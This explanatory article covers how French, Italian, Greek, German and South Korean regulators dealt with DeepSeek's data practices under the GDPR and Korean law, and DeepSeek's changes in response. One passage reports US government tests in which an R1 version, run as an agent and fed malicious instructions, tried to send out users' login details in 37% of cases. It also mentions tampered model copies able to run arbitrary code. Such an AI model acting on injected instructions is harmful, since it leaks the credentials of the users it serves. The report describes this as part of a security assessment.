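Even if Christakis is right, the GDPR still requires DeepSeek to have a legal basis for processing data, inform users, respect their rights, appoint an EU representative and keep data secure. The EDPB adds that processing is lawful only if the company takes account of risks abroad, including disproportionate government access. Poland's data protection authority, the UODO, had warned that the Chinese government has extensive powers to obtain personal data. That concern is about what Chinese law permits, so it does not depend on proof that officials have read anyone's chats.

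The Garante treated storage in China as a breach of Article 32, which Christakis and Raj consider more precise than Berlin's approach. However, its order contains only one sentence on the matter and does not explain which Chinese laws create the risk or what security measures would have been enough. A regulator would probably have to explain both for an Article 32 case to survive in court.

The possible fine also depends on which rule the regulator applies. A breach of Chapter V is subject to the higher of the GDPR's two ceilings, while a breach of Article 32 alone is subject to the lower one. A regulator can still reach the higher ceiling without proving a transfer if it shows a breach of the general security principle in Article 5.

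### The chatbot and the downloaded model

The transfer dispute does not arise if the woman's employer runs a downloaded copy of R1 on its own servers, because the prompt never reaches DeepSeek. Christakis notes that this also removes exposure to Chinese disclosure laws and to security failures at DeepSeek, such as the open database.

A French company can also build an app that sends its customers' questions to DeepSeek's servers through its API. DeepSeek's February policy makes the developer of such an app the controller for its users' data. The company's export of that data to DeepSeek therefore meets all three parts of the EDPB's test for a transfer.

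| How someone in France uses the model | Where the prompt goes | Does Chapter V apply? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot, for private questions | Directly to DeepSeek in China | Not to the collection, but to any handover to another company outside the EU |
| A French company's app that calls DeepSeek's servers | To the French company, then to DeepSeek in China | Yes, to the French company |
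| A copy on an employer's own servers in France | To the employer only | No |

Running a local copy has its own security risks. Christakis cites tests from October 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models. The center ran DeepSeek and American models as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and exposed them to malicious instructions. An updated version of R1 tried to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for the American models. Under Article 32, a French employer that gave the model access to personal data would have to guard against such attacks.

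Christakis also reports that the security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 files, but did find unsafe modified versions that could run arbitrary code on a user's computer. This gives some support to the Luxembourg authority's advice not to install the model at all, though a warning to download only the official files would have removed much of the danger.

Running the model locally does not resolve the questions about its training either. A model can memorise some of the personal data it was trained on, and every downloaded copy then contains that data. People in France may therefore have reason to ask what DeepSeek collected even if they have never used the chatbot. The published files are of limited help because DeepSeek released the model's parameters but not its training data.

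## What followed, from February 2025 to December 2026

As of December 2026, the CNIL is not publicly known to have issued a finding, order or fine against DeepSeek, or to have announced that it closed the matter. It may have taken a measure privately, dropped the case or left it open. Other authorities, above all South Korea's, got further, and DeepSeek changed some of its practices in response.

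### No published outcome in France

Christakis and Raj surveyed the regulatory reactions up to 29 January 2026 and recorded no French step after the original announcement. The CNIL did not mention DeepSeek in its annual report for 2025, published in May 2026. The report's list of the year's highlights has an entry for 30 January 2025, but it is about a study of how ten social networks let users access their data.

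The annual report does not identify every case, though. The panel that imposes the CNIL's sanctions decides whether to make each one public, and the CNIL does not name the recipients of its 143 formal notices. DeepSeek could therefore have received a sanction or a formal notice without the public knowing.

Any unpublished CNIL fine against DeepSeek in 2025 was smaller than 12 million euros, based on the published totals. The CNIL fined Google 325 million euros and the fashion retailer Shein 150 million that year, mainly over cookies, and all its other fines together came to less than 12 million. There are no such totals yet for 2026.

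It is also unclear how formally the CNIL questioned DeepSeek. The CNIL carried out 27 inspections by written questionnaire in 2025, and DeepSeek may have been the subject of one. If DeepSeek did not answer, the CNIL could have sanctioned it quickly under a simplified procedure, which it used that year against 14 organisations that ignored its requests. But fines under that procedure cannot exceed 20,000 euros, which would be unlikely to deter a company based in Hangzhou.

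### Possible reasons for the silence

The CNIL has not publicly explained its reasons, so they can only be inferred. The simplest explanation is confidentiality, since regulators often say little about open cases. But the CNIL does discuss some of them, and writes in the same annual report that it is supporting the Dutch authority in continuing proceedings over Uber.

A shortage of staff probably played a part. The CNIL gained six posts in 2025, none of them in its small AI department, and no posts in 2026. Complaints rose by more than 10% in 2025, and the CNIL also had to prepare for its new roles under the AI Act. But a separate directorate, with about 55 people (18% of the CNIL's staff), handles inspections and sanctions. A lack of AI specialists could explain a slow case, but it is a weaker explanation for the absence of any visible result after almost two years.

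The CNIL may also have preferred to work through the EDPB, whose task force became the forum for coordinating on DeepSeek in February 2025. In a summary of responses to its consultation on AI, the CNIL (2025) wrote that it was helping to draft guidelines on web scraping for AI training. This shows that it took general questions about AI to the European level, but is only weak evidence of what happened to the DeepSeek file.

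The CNIL imposed the Shein fine on the group's Irish subsidiary, which European courts could reach. DeepSeek had no European subsidiary. Investigating its training data would have taken a lot of work, and the CNIL might not have been able to collect any resulting fine. If the CNIL did put the case aside, this and its lack of staff seem the most likely reasons.

### What the CNIL published on AI in the meantime

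The CNIL eventually published a guide to help French users stop chatbot companies from training their models on users' conversations. The University of Lausanne's *Artificial Intelligence and privacy* describes the version of 16 October 2025, which covers DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the French chatbot Le Chat. The guide explains which menus to open and which forms to use, but it does not assess whether the companies comply with the GDPR, so DeepSeek's inclusion does not mean the CNIL found it compliant.

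The CNIL's *IA générative & vie privée*, a poster from May 2026, gives more general advice. It recommends comparing AI services and reading their privacy policies, doing without an account if possible, checking the settings that limit training, using temporary chats, and switching off the chat history. This is sensible for any chatbot, but it leaves users to judge privacy policies themselves, and regulators had found DeepSeek's inadequate.

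In the summer of 2025, the CNIL completed a set of 13 practical sheets and a checklist for developers. The sheet on "legitimate interest" matters most for DeepSeek, which came to rely mainly on that legal basis for training. The CNIL requires that the interest be legitimate, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the effect on people's rights not be disproportionate. Wanting to build a better chatbot could well meet the first requirement. DeepSeek would have more trouble with the other two, because it would have to explain why it needed people's private conversations and what it did to protect them.

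In June 2025 the CNIL launched PANAME, a project to develop software that tests whether an AI model contains personal data. Its partners are France's cybersecurity agency, the research institute Inria and a government digital expertise centre. Because R1 is open-weight, a regulator could in principle run such tests on a downloaded copy without DeepSeek's cooperation.

In December 2025 the CNIL also released an experimental tool for tracing how open models descend from one another. If a model has memorised someone's data, models built from it may contain the data too, and that person needs to know whom to ask to remove it. Removing data from copies already on other people's computers is harder than finding a model's descendants.

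### South Korea's inspection

Most of the changes DeepSeek is known to have made in 2025 were for South Korea. The dates in this table come from Christakis and Raj.

| Date (2025) | What DeepSeek did | For users in |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Published a privacy policy with a European section | Europe |
| 15 February | Withdrew its app from the app stores | South Korea |
| Late February | Appointed a local representative | South Korea |
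| 17 March | Let users keep their prompts out of training | South Korea |
| 28 March | Submitted a privacy policy in Korean | South Korea |
| 10 April | Stopped new transfers of prompts to Volcano Engine | South Korea |
| 28 April | Restored its app to the stores | South Korea |
| 28 May | Reported that it had appointed an EU representative | EU |
| 22 December | Updated its privacy policy again | Europe and elsewhere |

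South Korea's authority, the PIPC, had to send its first questions by email because DeepSeek had no representative in the country. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched its service worldwide. In its reply to the Garante, by contrast, it denied that European law applied.

On 24 April the PIPC published preliminary findings that DeepSeek had sent personal data to several companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. DeepSeek said it had shared prompts with Volcano Engine for cloud services, security and interface improvements, but the PIPC saw no need to transfer them. It told DeepSeek to destroy the data it had already transferred.

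DeepSeek accepted the PIPC's recommendations, which made them legally binding. It had to report on its compliance within 60 days, and the PIPC planned to inspect it at least twice a year. The suspension of new downloads lasted about ten weeks, during which people who already had the app could keep using it.

The PIPC had obtained the kind of information that the CNIL had said in January 2025 it wanted, about how the system worked and where the risks lay. The findings meant that European regulators could ask specifically whether DeepSeek had sent the prompts of people in France to Volcano Engine and, if so, whether it had stopped. Christakis and Raj do not report an answer for European users.

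They give three reasons for DeepSeek's greater cooperation in South Korea. The PIPC had a reputation for tough enforcement, based partly on an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. South Korea also had stricter rules on local representatives, and it may have mattered more to DeepSeek as a market than any single European country.

The value of the market is probably the most important reason, although Christakis and Raj offer it only as a possibility. An order to destroy a model is not much of a threat to a company abroad that has already let the world download its models. But DeepSeek wanted to get back into the Korean app stores, while it had told the Garante it had no plans for Italy. It also had only one authority to satisfy in South Korea, while about a dozen in Europe were asking questions or investigating, and it reportedly had fewer than 200 employees.

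### The Greek ruling and Berlin's notices

The Greek authority had the clearest success in Europe. On 21 May 2025 it ordered DeepSeek, in an interim ruling, to appoint an EU representative. A week later DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day.

Christakis and Raj also write that DeepSeek's policy of 14 February already named a representative, which seems inconsistent with the Greek ruling. They may have confused that policy with the later one, which names Prighter. The May date is more reliable because it fits what the Greek authority did.

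Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators get faster results from obligations that a company either has or has not met. The timing supports this, though other authorities had been complaining about the missing representative since January, and German authorities were checking for one too. Appointing a representative is also one of the easiest ways to satisfy a regulator, since DeepSeek only had to hire a firm and did not have to change how it handled anyone's data.

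The appointment gave the CNIL an EU address for its letters. Because it did not create a lead authority for DeepSeek, the CNIL could still act alone.

On 6 May, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to bring its data flows to China into line with the GDPR, stop them, or withdraw its apps from the German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, she reported the apps to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify an online platform of content they consider illegal and requires the platform to decide what to do about it. She had coordinated this step with three other German state authorities.

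Apple and Google did not remove the app. It was still in their German stores in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj. A notice under Article 16 is not an order, and this one depended on a disputed reading of the rules on data transfers. Christakis and Raj object that the notice left two private companies to settle a complicated question of data protection law, and that apps could become available in some EU countries but not others.

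They have a point, but the commissioner had few good alternatives. DeepSeek had ignored her request, and an order addressed to Hangzhou might have been ignored too. Apple and Google controlled access to the app and had offices in Europe. A notice based on a simpler breach might have been harder for them to reject, but by late June DeepSeek had fixed the simplest breach by appointing a representative.

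### The policy of December 2025 and the training opt-out

DeepSeek's European section of February 2025 addressed several of the early criticisms. It set out the legal basis for each purpose in a table and listed users' rights in more detail, including the right to complain to a data protection authority. The version of 22 December 2025, the latest that Christakis and Raj examined, also discloses more about training. In it, DeepSeek states that it trains on personal data and may collect "Public Personal Data" from online sources. Its legal basis for training is mainly legitimate interests, and sometimes consent.

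Accounts differ on whether Europeans could keep their chats out of DeepSeek's training data. Christakis and Raj write that the opt-out DeepSeek introduced in South Korea "remains absent from the EU-facing version of the service". Three months before they published, however, the CNIL had included DeepSeek in its guide to opting out.

Both could be partly right. Christakis and Raj base their detailed criticism on the privacy policy, in which they found no clear opt-out from training, only a general right to object. A company can offer a setting in its app without describing it in its policy, or accept objections through a form. The CNIL's guide is probably better evidence of what users could do in practice, because it was meant to give them working instructions. But the University of Lausanne does not specify whether the instructions for DeepSeek led to a switch or to a request that the company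 had to process. The difference matters because few people will write to a company to keep an ordinary chat out of its training data.

### Italy's order a year later

The Garante's order of 30 January 2025 was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj. It has no end date, so it still applies in December 2026 unless the Garante has since withdrawn it or a court has annulled it.

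OpenAI got its restriction lifted in 2023 by making changes. DeepSeek published its European policy two weeks after the order and appointed a representative four months after, but neither step ended the ban. Christakis and Raj attribute the different outcomes largely to the two companies' attitudes. They also note that OpenAI had Microsoft's backing and far more money for lawyers, and that DeepSeek may have been overwhelmed.

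### Did the European measures have any effect?

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators kept DeepSeek's market share low in the West but failed "spectacularly" to slow its growth elsewhere. Their figures do not really support either claim.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models increased by 960% in the nine months after the release of R1, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This figure counts downloads from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and not people using the chatbot. The Italian order never applied to downloads of the model. Because a local copy sends no prompts to China, some of these downloads may have reduced the problem that worried regulators.

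The market shares are more relevant because they are meant to measure use. Microsoft researchers estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe, while use in Europe and North America remained low. There is reason for some caution about these estimates, since Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and Microsoft's president has used the findings to warn of Chinese competition. But the general pattern is plausible, because American services are restricted or unavailable in several of the countries where DeepSeek is strongest, and a free chatbot is attractive where people cannot afford a subscription.

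European regulators had no power over users in Belarus or Ethiopia and were not trying to protect them, so high use of DeepSeek there does not mean that the regulators failed.

Low use in Europe doesn't mean that they succeeded either. Use was also low in the United States, where the restrictions that Christakis and Raj describe mainly covered government staff, devices and networks. Europeans and Americans both had ChatGPT and other well-known chatbots, and many had heard about the security problems. Several European governments had also banned DeepSeek from official devices for national security reasons. Comparing use in Italy and France before and after 30 January 2025 would better show what an order adds to an announcement of questions, but Christakis and Raj give no figures for either country.

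This also weakens their argument that Europe may have made itself more dependent on American AI by holding back DeepSeek, since that would follow only if regulators had held it back. The concern about dependence is real, though. A record from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, quotes the CNIL as telling an inquiry that companies, administrations and journalists were increasingly asking it about digital dependence. The CNIL partly attributed this increase to the positions of the American administration.

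Market share is an odd measure of data protection, which is supposed to make companies handle data lawfully however many users they have. By that standard, the European measures had some effect. DeepSeek had denied that the GDPR applied to it, but later published a section on Europeans' rights and appointed a representative in Vienna. These are mostly changes to documents and contacts. The PIPC checked what happened to people's prompts and got DeepSeek to stop sending them to another company, but no European authority is known to have done the same.
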